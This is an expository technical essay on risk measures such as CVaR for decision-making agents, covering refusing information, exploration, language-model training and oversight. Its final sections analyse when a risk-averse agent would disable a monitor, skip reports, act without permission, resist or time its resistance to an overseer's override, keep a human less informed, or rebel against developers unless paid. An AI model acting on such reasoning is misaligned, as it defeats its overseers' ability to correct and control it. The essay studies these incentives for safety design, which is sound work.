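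Anyone who thinks the original preferences are reasonable can reverse Wakker's argument. If an agent at A has good reason to want the highest average over the worst 10% of whole episodes, it has the same reason to refuse a signal that would reduce that average from 0.7 to 0. The refusal is a form of self-control, like leaving a credit card at home, and involves no fear of the truth or mistake in reasoning.

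This kind of self-control also shuts out useful information. Suppose the signal about B comes with an alarm that sounds half the time when the gamble on the left would pay −2, and never otherwise. A committed agent goes left at B unless it hears the alarm. It gets 2 with probability 0.9, 1 with probability 0.09, and 0 or −2 with probability 0.005 each, so its CVaR rises from 0.7 to 0.8. A re-evaluating agent that hears no alarm at B still has a chance of about 5% of losing 2 if it goes left, which gives left a CVaR of about −0.58. It therefore goes right whether or not it hears the alarm, and its policy is worth 0 from the start. A sophisticated agent foresees this and refuses both the signal and the alarm, even though a committed agent would gain from them. An engineer can avoid this loss by having the agent store b, whereas a person may have no way to hold to a plan except by refusing information.

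Irving LaValle, the remaining contributor to the commentaries, also concluded that people who violate the independence axiom should choose whole plans in advance. He warned that this is laborious, because the number of plans grows very quickly and planners can't replace a later part of the decision tree with a single number. To be safe, he wrote, they would have to include everything relevant about the future of the universe. Tracking the gap to the threshold removes most of the labor within an episode, but somebody still has to decide how much of the future to include by choosing where the episode starts and ends. LaValle found the axiom compelling, and suspected that most temptations to violate it come from leaving something out of the description of the outcomes, such as later regret.

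Self-control does not justify the nested agent's refusal of information, because the agent approves of its later choices. In a closer human parallel from Kelsey, someone who may carry a gene that causes death at around 40 might decline a test for it to avoid living with the knowledge, even if the result would not change any decision. Wakker answered that a person should be indifferent to the test if the result affects neither their actions nor their utility, and suspected that in this case it does affect their utility. The designer of a nested agent can likewise ask whether bad news along the way does real harm. If it does, for example because a bank must raise capital as soon as its estimated risk goes up, the news is not free and the agent has a good reason to avoid it. If it does not, the agent is giving up reward to avoid a penalty that exists only in its objective.

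## Exploration when bad outcomes weigh more

An agent that refuses free information is guarding against its own later choices or against learning something too early. But most of what an agent learns is not free, because it usually has to take an action to find out whether it works, and the result may be bad. An agent that declines such an experiment may have judged that the expected loss outweighs the value of what it would learn, and an expected-utility maximiser can decline for the same reason.

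Exploration happens at two levels. Within an episode, an agent may use its first few steps to find out what kind of situation it is in, and any losses from doing so count toward its risk measure. During training, an algorithm runs thousands of episodes to find a good policy. At this level, the risk measure is the criterion for the final policy and need not limit what the algorithm tries before then.

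### One unknown arm

The simplest model of exploration is the bandit problem, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among several options, called arms. Suppose a safe arm always pays 0, and an unknown arm has a payoff that is drawn afresh at the start of each episode and stays fixed for all N pulls in that episode. The unknown arm pays 1 per pull with probability 0.8 and −1 per pull with probability 0.2.

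One pull reveals the unknown arm's type, so the best way to explore is to pull it at once, keep pulling it if it pays 1, and otherwise switch to the safe arm. This gives a return of N with probability 0.8 and −1 with probability 0.2. The mean is 0.8N − 0.2, which is positive even for a single pull, so a risk-neutral agent always tries the arm.

If alpha is 0.2 or less, the worst fraction alpha of episodes contains only bad arms, and the CVaR of trying is −1. For a larger alpha,

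CVaR = (0.2 × −1 + (alpha − 0.2) × N) / alpha,

which is positive only if alpha is greater than 0.2 + 0.2/N. At alpha = 0.25, the agent tries the arm if it has more than 4 pulls, and at alpha = 0.21 it needs more than 20. At 0.2 or below it never tries, even with a million pulls ahead of it and only 1 to lose.

Nothing uncertain remains after the first pull, so static and nested CVaR agree, and the committed, re-evaluating and nested agents all make the same choice. There is no plan to abandon, so time-inconsistency does not cause the refusal. An exponential-utility agent, which satisfies the independence axiom, also refuses for any N once β reaches log 5 (about 1.61), so the refusal does not depend on violating that axiom.

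The agents differ in how much return they would give up for a label that reveals the arm's type. None of them is worse off reading the label if doing so leaves the return unchanged. But if reading it subtracts 0.01 from the return, a CVaR agent at alpha = 0.1 will decline, even though the label would raise the mean return by nearly 0.8N. Its worst tenth of episodes would return −0.01 instead of 0, and CVaR at 0.1 gives no weight to the 80% of episodes in which the label helps. An exponential-utility agent with β = 2 also refuses to pull the unknown arm, but with N = 10 it would give up to about 0.80 of return for the label, because its utility function gives those episodes some weight.

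### A second unknown arm

The designs lead to different behavior when the agent has another unknown arm to try after a failure. Suppose a second unknown arm has the same odds as the first and is independent of it, with N = 10 and alpha = 0.1. The agent could try one arm, move on to the other if the first is bad, and return to the safe arm if both are. It would then receive 10 with probability 0.8, 8 with probability 0.16 and −2 with probability 0.04. The CVaR, which is the average over the worst 10% of episodes, is therefore (0.04 × −2 + 0.06 × 8) / 0.1 = 4.

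| Agent | What it does | Mean | CVaR at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committed | tries both arms if it has to | 9.2 | 4 |
| Re-evaluating, naive | tries one arm, gives up if it is bad | 7.8 | −1 |
| Re-evaluating, sophisticated | stays with the safe arm | 0 | 0 |
| Nested | stays with the safe arm | 0 | 0 |
| Exponential-utility, β = 2 | stays with the safe arm | 0 | 0 |

After a bad first arm, the re-evaluating agent faces the one-arm problem again at the same alpha and gives up. The naive version's plan doesn't account for this, so it runs an experiment and then abandons the search that justified it. This is the worst policy in the table by the owner's measure, although its mean is far above 0. The sophisticated version's plan accounts for giving up, so it never starts the search.

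The nested agent refuses for a different reason. It values the position after a bad first arm at 0, since it would play safe from there, which makes the first pull worth −1. The last three agents in the table would refuse to explore however many unknown arms they had. The committed agent will explore at any alpha above zero if it has enough arms and enough pulls, because the chance that every arm is bad shrinks by a factor of five with each added arm.

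So re-evaluation can suppress exploration, but only when the agent might have to keep searching after a failure. If one experiment is enough to answer the question, whether the agent explores depends only on how cautious it is.

### Planning over beliefs

Evidence usually builds up over many steps, so an agent that explores well has to plan for how its beliefs will change. A Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process includes the agent's belief about its environment in the state. The agent starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible environment, and updates it by Bayes' rule after every step. When it plans, it averages the transition probabilities of these environments, weighted by its current belief. The type of the unknown arm is then an ordinary chance event, which the first pull reveals. The agent needs no special rule for exploring, because its planning already accounts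 for how the information from a pull can improve later choices.

A neural network can acquire this behaviour without doing the calculation explicitly. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (Grau-Moya, Delétang et al., 2022) explains that training an agent with memory across many environments produces a policy that acts as if it updated beliefs and maximised the mean. Such a policy is neutral towards risk, where the probabilities are known, as in roulette. It is also neutral towards ambiguity, where the probabilities are unknown, because it treats its best guess at the odds as the true odds. An ambiguity-averse agent instead keeps several priors and judges each action by the least favourable one. As it gathers evidence, the priors converge and its behaviour approaches that of the neutral agent, but this happens only if it is willing to explore.

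*Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2021) applies static CVaR to the total return of a Bayes-adaptive process and proves that the resulting policy guards against both a bad environment and bad luck. The opponent from earlier sections can multiply the probability of each complete path by at most 1/alpha. It can use part of that factor to make bad environments more likely and the rest to make bad transitions within each environment more likely. With one unknown arm, multiplying the probability of the bad type by 5 makes it certain, which the limit allows exactly when alpha is 0.2 or less. A CVaR agent with a single prior therefore behaves much like an ambiguity-averse agent with many priors.

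To find a policy, Rigter and colleagues treat the problem as a game between the agent and this opponent. They apply Monte Carlo tree search, which estimates the value of a move by simulating many continuations and concentrating on the promising ones. Because the opponent can choose any weights within its budget, they use Bayesian optimisation to select the weights most worth simulating.

The game tracks the agent's risk level, so it has the fault that Hau and colleagues later found in that method. Their counterexamples for known environments apply here too, because a known environment is a special case of an uncertain one. The test scores are still meaningful, because Rigter and colleagues ran each finished policy for 2,000 episodes and measured its returns.

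In one test, the agent starts with 10 and bets 0, 1, 2, 5 or 10 in each of six rounds. It does not know its chance of winning a round. The prior puts the average chance at 10/11, but losing the first bet raises the probability of losing the next from 9% to 55%. In the other test, a car drives to a destination over four types of road, learning their travel times as it goes. The table gives each method's CVaR at the level it was set to maximise. The last method maximises the mean.

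| Method | Betting, alpha 0.03 | Betting, alpha 0.2 | Driving, alpha 0.03 | Driving, alpha 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search against the opponent | 9.98 | 20.09 | 23.51 | 27.76 |
| Value iteration on risk levels and beliefs | 10.00 | 20.77 | too slow | too slow |
| Value iteration on averaged probabilities | 0.00 | 19.33 | 20.65 | 20.42 |
| Policy gradient | 2.90 | 19.85 | 23.92 | 24.70 |
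| Risk-neutral tree search | 0.00 | 17.07 | 5.56 | 21.46 |

Rigter and colleagues say their method significantly outperforms the others. It came first in only one of the four columns but was close to the best in the other three. No other method that ran on both tests did well in all four.

The betting results show the same pattern as those for the unknown arm. At alpha = 0.03, the tree-search agent finished with an average of 10.00, its starting amount, so it almost never bet. The first bet loses 9% of the time, three times the 3% tail. At alpha = 0.2, the agent did bet, and its mean rose to 46.84, compared with 59.36 for the risk-neutral agent.

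At alpha = 0.03, a planner that replaced the prior with its average chose to bet, and it lost everything in the worst 3% of episodes. The planner treated the rounds as independent, so it put the chance of losing all six at about 1 in 1.8 million. Under the prior, the chance is about 1.9%, because an agent that keeps losing is probably in a game it cannot win.

### Mice near an unfamiliar object

A team led by Akiti recorded 26 mice in a familiar arena with a new object near one corner. Nothing in the arena could reward or harm them. All the mice began with cautious visits, keeping their tails behind them and their noses towards the object. In *Individual differences in tail risk sensitive exploration using Bayes-adaptive Markov decision processes*, Shen and Dayan (2025) sorted the mice by what they did next. Twelve brave mice then approached confidently, with their tails exposed, and later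 visited less. Five intermediate mice also became confident but kept up a steady rate of visits. Nine timid mice never made a confident approach.

Shen and Dayan fitted a Bayes-adaptive model to each mouse, in which the animal maximises nested CVaR. The simulated mouse can stay in a nest or visit the object for two, three or four time steps. It assumes that a predator may notice it during a visit, and that this hazard grows the longer it stays at the object. A confident visit lets it learn faster but leaves it less likely to escape. Because no predator ever comes, each visit lowers the estimated hazard. The hazard of a long visit includes that of its early steps, so short visits make long ones look safer too.

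The model reproduced the behavior of brave mice with a higher alpha and weakly held beliefs about the hazard. In the example shown, the estimated hazard fell almost to zero after ten visits. To reproduce timid mice, the model needed a lower alpha and firmly held, pessimistic beliefs. These mice made only the shortest visits, which barely changed those beliefs, and during the experiment their urge to explore ran down before they had learned that the object was safe. Shen and Dayan call this self-censoring.

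The model predicts that even the timid mice would have become confident eventually, though possibly after a very long time, whereas the bandit agent at alpha = 0.2 never does. This is because a mouse can learn from short, cautious visits that carry little risk, while the bandit agent can learn only by taking the full risk of a pull. A designer can therefore do a good deal to keep a cautious agent learning by giving it low-risk ways to test things.

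The study is weak evidence that mice maximise CVaR. Risk aversion and pessimistic beliefs have nearly the same effect on the model, and the data could not separate them. A risk-neutral version with different beliefs for each mouse fitted the full range of behaviour equally well, but a version in which the mice differed only in alpha did not. Shen and Dayan also fitted the model to nine mice that already knew the object but met it in a new setting. Their fitted alpha was higher than that of the brave mice in the main experiment, which would be odd if alpha were a stable trait.

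Shen and Dayan also assumed part of the mouse's drive to explore. A full Bayesian model would calculate how much the mouse could gain by learning about possible rewards. They found that this took too much computation, so they used a heuristic bonus, a pool that drains while the mouse is at the object and refills while it is in the nest. The timing of the timid mice's retreat depends on how fast that pool drains. Shen and Dayan also chose nested CVaR because it takes little computation, so the fit provides little evidence about which design describes a mouse best.

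Pessimistic beliefs fade with experience but risk aversion does not, so a better experiment could test whether an animal stays cautious across a series of environments, even after learning how dangerous each one is. An animal that did would be showing risk aversion.

Early evidence also suggests that which design is more cautious can change when agents explore. Mahajan and Seymour cite preliminary work by Sui and colleagues on a task in which people earn money by pumping up a balloon and lose the money if it bursts. Within a single trial, the committed agent was more cautious than the nested one at the same alpha, whereas the nested agent is more cautious in the gridworld and in the case with two unknown arms.

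### People who stay with what they know

Gagne and Dayan reanalysed the choices of volunteers who also had to learn by trying. On each of 200 trials, a volunteer's first choice led to one of two states, with probabilities of 70% and 30%. The volunteer then chose between two options, each of which paid out with a probability that drifted from trial to trial, and could find out how good an option currently was only by choosing it.

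The fitted model keeps an estimated payoff for each option and the uncertainty of that estimate. The uncertainty shrinks when the person chooses the option and grows when they don't. CVaR gives an option a lower value when its estimate is more uncertain, so an option the person has not tried for a while looks worse. At alpha = 0.1, an option with an estimated payoff of 0.5 and the highest uncertainty the model allows is worth about 0.

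Gagne and Dayan showed the effect by simulating a person who has been choosing one option, which then stops giving rewards. The risk-neutral version switched to the alternative on trial 10, and the versions with alpha at 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 switched on trials 11, 12 and 13 respectively. The delay looks like slow learning or a habit of repeating choices to an observer who doesn't account for risk aversion. When Gagne and Dayan added CVaR to the model, they estimated faster learning and weaker habits for the people whose fitted parameters were clearly risk-averse.

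The improvement in fit was small, averaging 2.67 points on a score of about 370 across all 792 volunteers. The model also assigns no value to what a choice might reveal, and Gagne and Dayan say they did not explore information gathering. The simulated person avoids an unfamiliar option because of its immediate risk, as a bandit agent with one pull left would. The results are therefore consistent with risk aversion discouraging exploration, but they do not show that anyone weighed the risks of exploring against its benefits and decided not to explore.

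### Optimistic training for a cautious policy

A training algorithm is in a different position from all these agents. Suppose the unknown arm has the same type in every episode. If it is the good type, a policy that always pulls it returns N every time, so its CVaR is N at any alpha. The algorithm's uncertainty about the type is not part of the finished policy's risk, and a few bad episodes among thousands are worth accepting to resolve it.

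Researchers measure this price as regret. Over K training episodes, the CVaR regret is

the sum over episodes of (the best achievable CVaR − the CVaR of the policy used in that episode).

For returns scaled to lie between 0 and 1, Wang, Kallus and Sun (2023), in *Near-Minimax-Optimal Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with CVaR*, prove that no algorithm can guarantee a regret that grows more slowly than

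√(S × A × K / alpha),

where S and A are again the numbers of states and actions. A smaller alpha therefore makes learning harder for every algorithm.

The proof relies on pairs of arms that are hard to tell apart. At alpha = 0.1, an arm that pays 1 with probability 0.90 and otherwise 0 has a CVaR of 0, and an arm that pays 1 with probability 0.91 has a CVaR of 0.1. At alpha = 0.01, arms with probabilities of 0.990 and 0.991 have the same gap in CVaR. Telling the second pair apart takes roughly ten times as many pulls, because the arms differ only in how often they fail, and both fail only about one time in a hundred.

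Wang and colleagues also give an algorithm, built on the method that tracks the gap to the threshold b. Before each episode it does the following:

1. For every state, gap and action, it estimates the mean shortfall below the threshold from the data so far.
2. It subtracts a bonus from each estimate, which is large for actions it has seldom tried and shrinks as it tries them more.
3. It picks the policy and the b with the best CVaR according to these adjusted figures, and runs that policy for one episode.

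Subtracting from the shortfall makes unfamiliar actions look safer than the data justify. When the algorithm tries such an action, it either finds a useful safe action or collects data that correct the estimate. An earlier algorithm by Bastani and colleagues, which Wang and colleagues describe, works on the same principle by assuming that any unexplored state leads to the highest possible reward. An algorithm can thus learn a policy that avoids risk by seeking out what it knows least about.

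For returns in general, Wang and colleagues proved only that regret grows no faster than √(S × A × K) / alpha. They matched the lower limit under the extra condition that returns are spread smoothly, so that no single value has positive probability. The two-stage example fails this condition, as does any environment with a few fixed payoffs. Chen (2026), in *Continuity-Free Near-Minimax Leading-Order Regret for CVaR-UCBVI*, removes the condition without changing the algorithm.

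The key step in Chen's proof bounds the variance of the shortfall. With rewards that are never negative, a threshold of b = 0 produces no shortfall and scores 0 in the CVaR formula. The algorithm picks the b with the highest score, so its score, b − (1/alpha) × (estimated mean shortfall), is at least 0. The estimated mean shortfall is therefore at most alpha × b, which is at most alpha because b is at most 1. A quantity between 0 and 1 has a variance no larger than its mean, so the variance of the shortfall is also at most alpha, plus a term for estimation error. Low variance makes the shortfall easier to learn, whatever the distribution looks like.

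Under the improved bound, the number of episodes needed to reach a given average regret is proportional to 1/alpha. That means 10 times as many episodes at alpha = 0.1 as for the mean, and 100 times as many at alpha = 0.01. Under the bound that Wang and colleagues proved for returns of any kind, the factors are 100 and 10,000.

Chen notes that other terms, which still grow as 1/alpha, can dominate for a long time. In a problem with 10 states, 4 actions and 10 steps at alpha = 0.1, they dominate for the first 1.6 billion episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms. The result also assumes that the algorithm knows the reward probabilities and must learn only the transitions. The paper is a recent single-author preprint.

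Low regret does not guarantee safe exploration, although Wang and colleagues say it does. Regret is a total over all episodes. If it grows slowly, bad policies become rare, but early episodes can still be as bad as the environment allows. Such episodes are unacceptable when each one is a patient's treatment, though they do no harm in a simulator.

Mahajan and Seymour accordingly separate methods that change the objective from methods that change how an agent explores. CVaR belongs to the first group. They include a method by Gehring and Precup in the second group. It adds a bonus to actions whose results the algorithm already predicts well, the opposite of an optimistic bonus. This makes training safer but steers the algorithm towards the parts of the environment where it has least to learn.

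Policy gradients on whole episodes use no optimistic bonus, and with CVaR they can fail to learn from successful episodes. The formula from Tamar and colleagues counts only episodes that return less than the alpha-quantile. Suppose a policy reaches a goal worth 1 in 30% of episodes and gets 0 in the rest. At alpha = 0.1 the quantile is 0. No episode returns less than that, so the gradient is zero and the policy learns nothing from its successes. Even raising the success rate to 80% would leave the CVaR at 0, because it rises only once the policy succeeds more than 90% of the time.

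### Risk-seeking training of language models

If a cautious objective can make an algorithm fail to learn from rare successes, an objective that favours good outcomes might help it learn from them. Researchers have tried this when training large language models to solve mathematical problems. In a common method called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the model writes a group of answers to each problem and a program scores them. Training then makes answers that score above the group's average more likely.

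*Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that training on the mean reward often raises a model's accuracy on a single attempt without widening the range of problems it can solve. A pretrained model is strongly biased towards certain kinds of solution, and training on the mean reinforces whichever of them work tolerably well. Pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct, then stagnates or falls. In an example from *RSPO* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2025), one policy has a mean reward of 6 and another a mean of 5, so training on the mean favours the first. But the better of two attempts is worth 6 on average under the first policy and 7.5 under the second. A policy that always earns 6 and one that earns 10 or 0 with equal probability would give these figures.

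Jiang and colleagues replace the mean reward for each problem with

(1/κ) × log E[e^(κr)],

where r is the reward and κ is positive. This is the entropic risk measure with a negative β, and it approaches the best possible reward as κ grows. Only the weight that training gives to each answer changes, so the method needs little new code.

The new weights are larger for hard problems. For example, suppose the model answers each problem 16 times, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Training on the mean reward gives the same total weight to a hard problem the model solves once as to an easy one it solves 15 times. With κ = 2, the hard problem gets five times the weight of the easy one.

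Training on the mean reward can make a policy less likely to choose the best arm. Suppose three arms give rewards of 1, 0.6 and 0, and a policy chooses them with probabilities 0.01, 0.70 and 0.29. Its mean reward is 0.43. A gradient step changes each arm's score in proportion to its probability times its advantage over the mean, which is 0.01 × 0.57 = 0.0057 for the best arm and 0.70 × 0.17 = 0.119 for the second. The second arm's score rises about twenty times as much, so a small step lowers the best arm's probability. With κ = 6, the same step raises it.

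Jiang and colleagues prove that this can happen to training on the mean whenever there is a middling action, and that a large enough κ always prevents it. In their test with 100 arms, the policy started concentrated on an arm with a reward of 0.6, while the best arm's reward was 1. The policy's reward stayed near 0.6 when κ was below 4, and the policy found the best arm when κ was 4 or more. They also prove that raising κ beyond a certain point slows improvement.

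They then trained five open language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters and tested them on six sets of mathematical problems. They report that pass@k was consistently higher than with ordinary GRPO, while single-attempt accuracy stayed level or improved. *On the Entropy Dynamics in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) also finds that GRPO explores too little, but uses a remedy other than a risk-seeking objective. It limits the updates that make a model's answers less varied, and reports gains in both pass@k and single-attempt accuracy.

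A risk-seeking objective suits this setting because the checker always gives the same answer the same score. The only randomness is in what the model writes, and a model that always writes a correct answer is optimal under the mean, a risk-seeking objective and CVaR. The choice of objective therefore affects only how training reaches that model. When the environment is itself random, the objective can also change which behavior training produces. With κ = 2, an agent values a 1% chance of winning 10 at about 7.7, so it would choose that gamble over a certain 7. An optimistic bonus shrinks as the agent gathers data, but this preference for gambles remains until the engineer changes the objective.

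## Accepting information that serves oversight

People who deploy an AI system usually want to inspect its work, follow its progress and be able to stop it. A cautious agent might welcome such oversight, since a human check can prevent disasters. It might also resist, either because it would rather not learn something before choosing or because it expects the human to change its plan.

### The off-switch game

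Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, model a robot that has an action in mind but does not know whether a human would want it. The action is worth U to the human, and U may be negative. The robot has three options:

- It can act at once, bypassing the human, for a payoff of U.
- It can switch itself off, for a payoff of 0.
- It can propose the action and wait. The human then lets it go ahead, for a payoff of U, or switches it off, for a payoff of 0.

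The robot tries to maximise the human's utility, but only the human knows U. A rational human approves the action if U is at least 0 and vetoes it otherwise, so waiting pays whichever is larger, U or 0. The robot's gain from waiting, compared with the better of its other options, is

E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0).

The robot's expected gain from letting the human decide is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks that U could be either positive or negative. The human's decision tells the robot whether U is positive, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this result to the theorem that free information never hurts an expected-utility maximiser.

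The incentive weakens if the human makes mistakes. When the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the gain from waiting is

σ² × (how strongly the human's approval responds to U, on average) − |μ| × (the probability that the human overrules the robot's best guess).

A robot therefore waits for its overseer when it is uncertain and the overseer is competent, but not when it is confident and the overseer is erratic. For example, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch. They also note that the human is the robot's only source of information in their model. With other sources, the robot might disable the switch, learn what it needed to know and then decide for itself.

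### A risk-averse robot

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues consider only expected utility, but the game extends easily to other risk measures. If the human vetoes exactly the harmful actions, waiting yields at least as much utility as either acting or switching off, whatever U turns out to be. Waiting therefore scores at least as high as both under any risk measure that never falls when an outcome improves.

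This covers every agent that judges waiting by its final distribution of payoffs. The nested agent learns the verdict before it sees the outcome, which could lower its valuation of waiting. Under CVaR this does not happen, because a veto is the worst result of waiting and the approved cases contain no losses. An exact veto is as useful to the robot as perfect information about U, so the result agrees with Schlee's theorem.

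The guarantee no longer holds if the human can err. Suppose the action's value U is 10 with probability 0.95 and −20 with probability 0.05. The table compares a human who never errs with one who gives the wrong verdict 10% of the time, regardless of U. The numbers follow from the definitions of the three measures.

| Objective | Act at once | Switch off | Wait, human never errs | Wait, human errs 10% of the time |
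|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 8.5 | 0 | 9.5 | 8.45 |
| CVaR at 0.1 | −5 | 0 | 5 | −1 |
| Exponential utility, β = 0.1 | 3.30 | 0 | 9.18 | 7.10 |

With a perfect overseer, risk aversion strengthens the case for waiting. The mean-maximising robot gains 1 by waiting, and the CVaR robot gains 5. With the fallible overseer, the mean-maximising robot narrowly prefers to bypass the human. The CVaR robot switches itself off instead of waiting, because half a percent of cases still end at −20 and nearly all the rest of its worst 10% are vetoes worth 0. Only the exponential-utility robot still waits, because its measure gives some weight to the 85.5% of cases in which the human approves a good action.

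The CVaR robot can place no value on the human's verdict even when the human never errs. If the action is harmful with probability 0.2, the worst 10% of outcomes after waiting are all vetoes. Waiting is then worth 0, the same as switching off, so even the smallest penalty for asking would make the robot prefer to switch off. A robot that shuts itself down is safe in one sense, but *The Off-Switch Game* was meant to produce one that consults its overseer. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) explicitly requires that a well-designed agent neither block nor force its own shutdown, and that it pursue its task effectively the rest of the time.

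### When the human knows less than the agent

The original game also assumes that the human knows everything the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop this assumption but keep a rational human who shares the agent's payoff. In one of their examples, an assistant has obtained some code that will delete files from the human's computer. The human knows which version of the operating system is running, and the assistant knows which version the code was written for. The four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

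| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always waits, the human does best by approving on version 2.0 and vetoing on version 1.0, for an average payoff of 1. If the assistant instead runs legacy code without asking and waits only when it has modern code, the average rises to 1.75, the highest the two can achieve.

Risk aversion alone does not restore the incentive to wait. The second policy yields 3 instead of 0 when legacy code runs on version 1.0, and the same as before in the other three cases. Because it is at least as good in every case, the dominance argument that favoured waiting in the original game now favours acting without permission. At alpha = 0.1, both policies have a CVaR of −1, because legacy code fails on version 2.0 under either one. A pair that maximised CVaR would avoid that failure, for instance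 by having the assistant switch itself off whenever it has legacy code. This gives a CVaR of 0, the best possible at that level.

Garber and colleagues also show that a better-informed human can receive less deference. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the assistant always waits if the human sees only the first digit of the version number. If the human sees the full number, the assistant runs one type of code without asking, and the average payoff rises from 1 to 4/3. However, one of the six equally likely cases now ends at −2, whereas none ended below 0 before, so CVaR at 0.1 falls from 0 to −2. Caution does help preserve deference here, because a pair that maximised CVaR would have no reason to make this change.

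If the assistant can tell the human everything it has observed, it can always wait without loss. Limited communication can make it wait less often. Garber and colleagues also consider a human who ignores what the assistant's decision to wait reveals. Giving that human more information can lower the average payoff, so the assistant may have a reason to keep the human less informed. The agents in these examples maximise an expected payoff that they share with the human, so an agent can avoid oversight even if it is not risk-averse and its aims do not conflict with the human's.

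### Reports that reach the agent

In the two-stage example, the signal about B can represent a progress report that the agent receives from a monitor before choosing between left and right. For the reason Wakker gave, the sophisticated re-evaluating agent would give up as much as 0.7 to avoid the report, by skipping a checkpoint or disabling the monitor. A nested agent that would otherwise learn only the final result would do the same.

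Both agents object to receiving the information themselves, but they have nothing to hide from the overseer. A report that goes only to the overseer, who does nothing with it until the episode ends, does not make them worse off. An engineer can therefore remove this objection by keeping the monitor's output from the agent until it has chosen. This is harder when the agent can infer the result, for example from whether an inspector lets it continue.

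The number of reports also affects how a nested agent values a project. Suppose a project has a normally distributed return with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 4, made up of four independent and equally risky stages. If the agent learns only the final total, the project's CVaR at 0.1 is 10 − 1.755 × 4, or about 3, and the agent accepts it over a sure 0. If it receives a report after each stage, the risk penalties for the four stages add up to twice the penalty for the total, so the project is worth about −4 and the agent turns it down. The agent would give up almost 3 to have the interim reports cancelled, even if nobody planned to act on them. More reports do not always lower a nested value, since early news raised it in the lottery over losses of 50 and 100. But an engineer who tightens supervision of a nested agent may find that it stops taking on useful work.

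### An overseer with a different standard

The committed agent does not object to the report about B, but it can object to what an overseer does with it. Suppose the report also goes to a human who can override the agent at B and who applies CVaR at 0.1 afresh to the options there. This overseer forces the agent to go right, which lowers the CVaR of the whole episode from 0.7 to 0. The committed agent would therefore accept a loss of up to 0.7 in CVaR to prevent the override.

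The agent can wait until it lands in B to resist the override. Its CVaR is 0.7 − c whether it gives up an amount c of return only in B or in every episode, because the worst 10% of episodes are exactly the ones that reach B. Giving up c only in B lowers its mean return by a tenth as much. An agent that breaks ties in CVaR by mean return would therefore leave the override in place until the overseer was about to use it, and resist then.

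Other agents conflict with other overseers. The table gives the most each agent would give up to prevent two kinds of override, calculated from the values in earlier sections. A negative figure means the agent would give up something to have the override.

| Agent | Forced right, judged at A | Forced right, judged at B | Forced left, judged at A | Forced left, judged at B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Re-evaluating, sophisticated | 0 | 0 | −0.7 | 2 |
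| Committed | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Nested | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Exponential-utility, β = 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.031 | 0.068 |

The re-evaluating agent would give up as much as 0.7 at A to have an overseer hold it to its plan, but at B it would give up as much as 2 to be rid of that overseer.

The last row shows that this motive does not depend on violating the independence axiom. An overseer with β = 0.5 would force an agent with β = 1 to go left, and the agent would accept a small loss to prevent it. Any agent whose aims differ from its overseer's has such a motive, and the motive grows with the difference. Time-inconsistency is a less obvious source of such a difference. The committed agent and its overseer may have agreed on CVaR at 0.1 when the episode began, and they disagree at B only because one of them restarts the calculation there.

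Whether the overseer or the agent is right depends on whom the episodes affect. If they all affect one owner, the override is a mistake, and showing the overseer the agent's threshold b might prevent it. If each affects a different person, the overseer may have good reason to step in. The committed agent resists equally in both cases because it treats its objective as settled.

The off-switch game suggests a remedy. An agent that was unsure which standard its owner wanted could treat an override as evidence about that standard, as the robot in the game treats a veto as evidence about U. The agent would still have to believe that the overseer usually judges well. If it expected overseers to restart the calculation by mistake, it would see this overseer as similar to the fallible human in the earlier table.

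### Risk aversion as a safety measure

In Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill argue for making AI systems risk-averse so that people can bargain with them. A misaligned AI, whose goals differ from those its developers intended, might rebel because it has little to lose. They propose paying AIs to cooperate and training them so that modest payments are enough.

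The paper recommends exponential utility over the AI's wealth, with β = 0.01 per dollar in its main example. If a rebellion has a 50% chance of success and the AI assigns only a 51% probability to people keeping their promise to pay, a promised payment of about $394 makes cooperation the better option. This holds however much the AI could gain by rebelling, because the utility function has an upper limit. A risk-neutral AI would cooperate only if promised more than half the resources of the universe.

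The paper's main applications include oversight. Developers could pay an AI to reveal that it is misaligned, and could use audits to discourage bad work that is hard to detect. Even a weak audit can have a strong effect on this kind of agent. Suppose an audit catches bad work 10% of the time, and the AI expects payment for good work with probability 0.95. Under the paper's utility function, a payment of about $295 makes good work the better choice, even if bad work that escaped the audit always gained the AI the whole universe.

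CVaR would not provide the same protection. Suppose a rebellion succeeds with probability 0.92 and payment arrives with probability 0.95. The exponential-utility AI still cooperates for about $346. For an AI that maximizes CVaR at alpha = 0.1, rebelling is worth 20% of the prize and cooperating is worth half the payment, so the payment would have to exceed 40% of the universe. CVaR protects against bad outcomes, but once the chance of failure is below 10%, it puts no limit on how much a large prize can count.

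Forethought's paper also argues for exponential utility because it satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, which gives a reflective AI less reason to abandon it. An agent with exponential utility that refuses a gamble once will also refuse any number of repetitions of it, which prevents many copies of an AI from jointly taking gambles that each would refuse alone.

The paper lists several weaknesses. An AI that is nearly certain of success will still rebel, and one that is too risk-averse may steal a small sum it is sure to get instead of waiting for a larger payment. Risk aversion can also produce the override conflict, in which an AI that cares greatly about avoiding catastrophe may disobey an instruction that it thinks makes one more likely. Payment helps, because the AI can spend it on limiting the damage. But if an instruction multiplied a very small risk of catastrophe by 1,000,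 the AI would obey only if it were more than 99.9% sure that it would receive its payment and be able to spend it if a catastrophe occurred.

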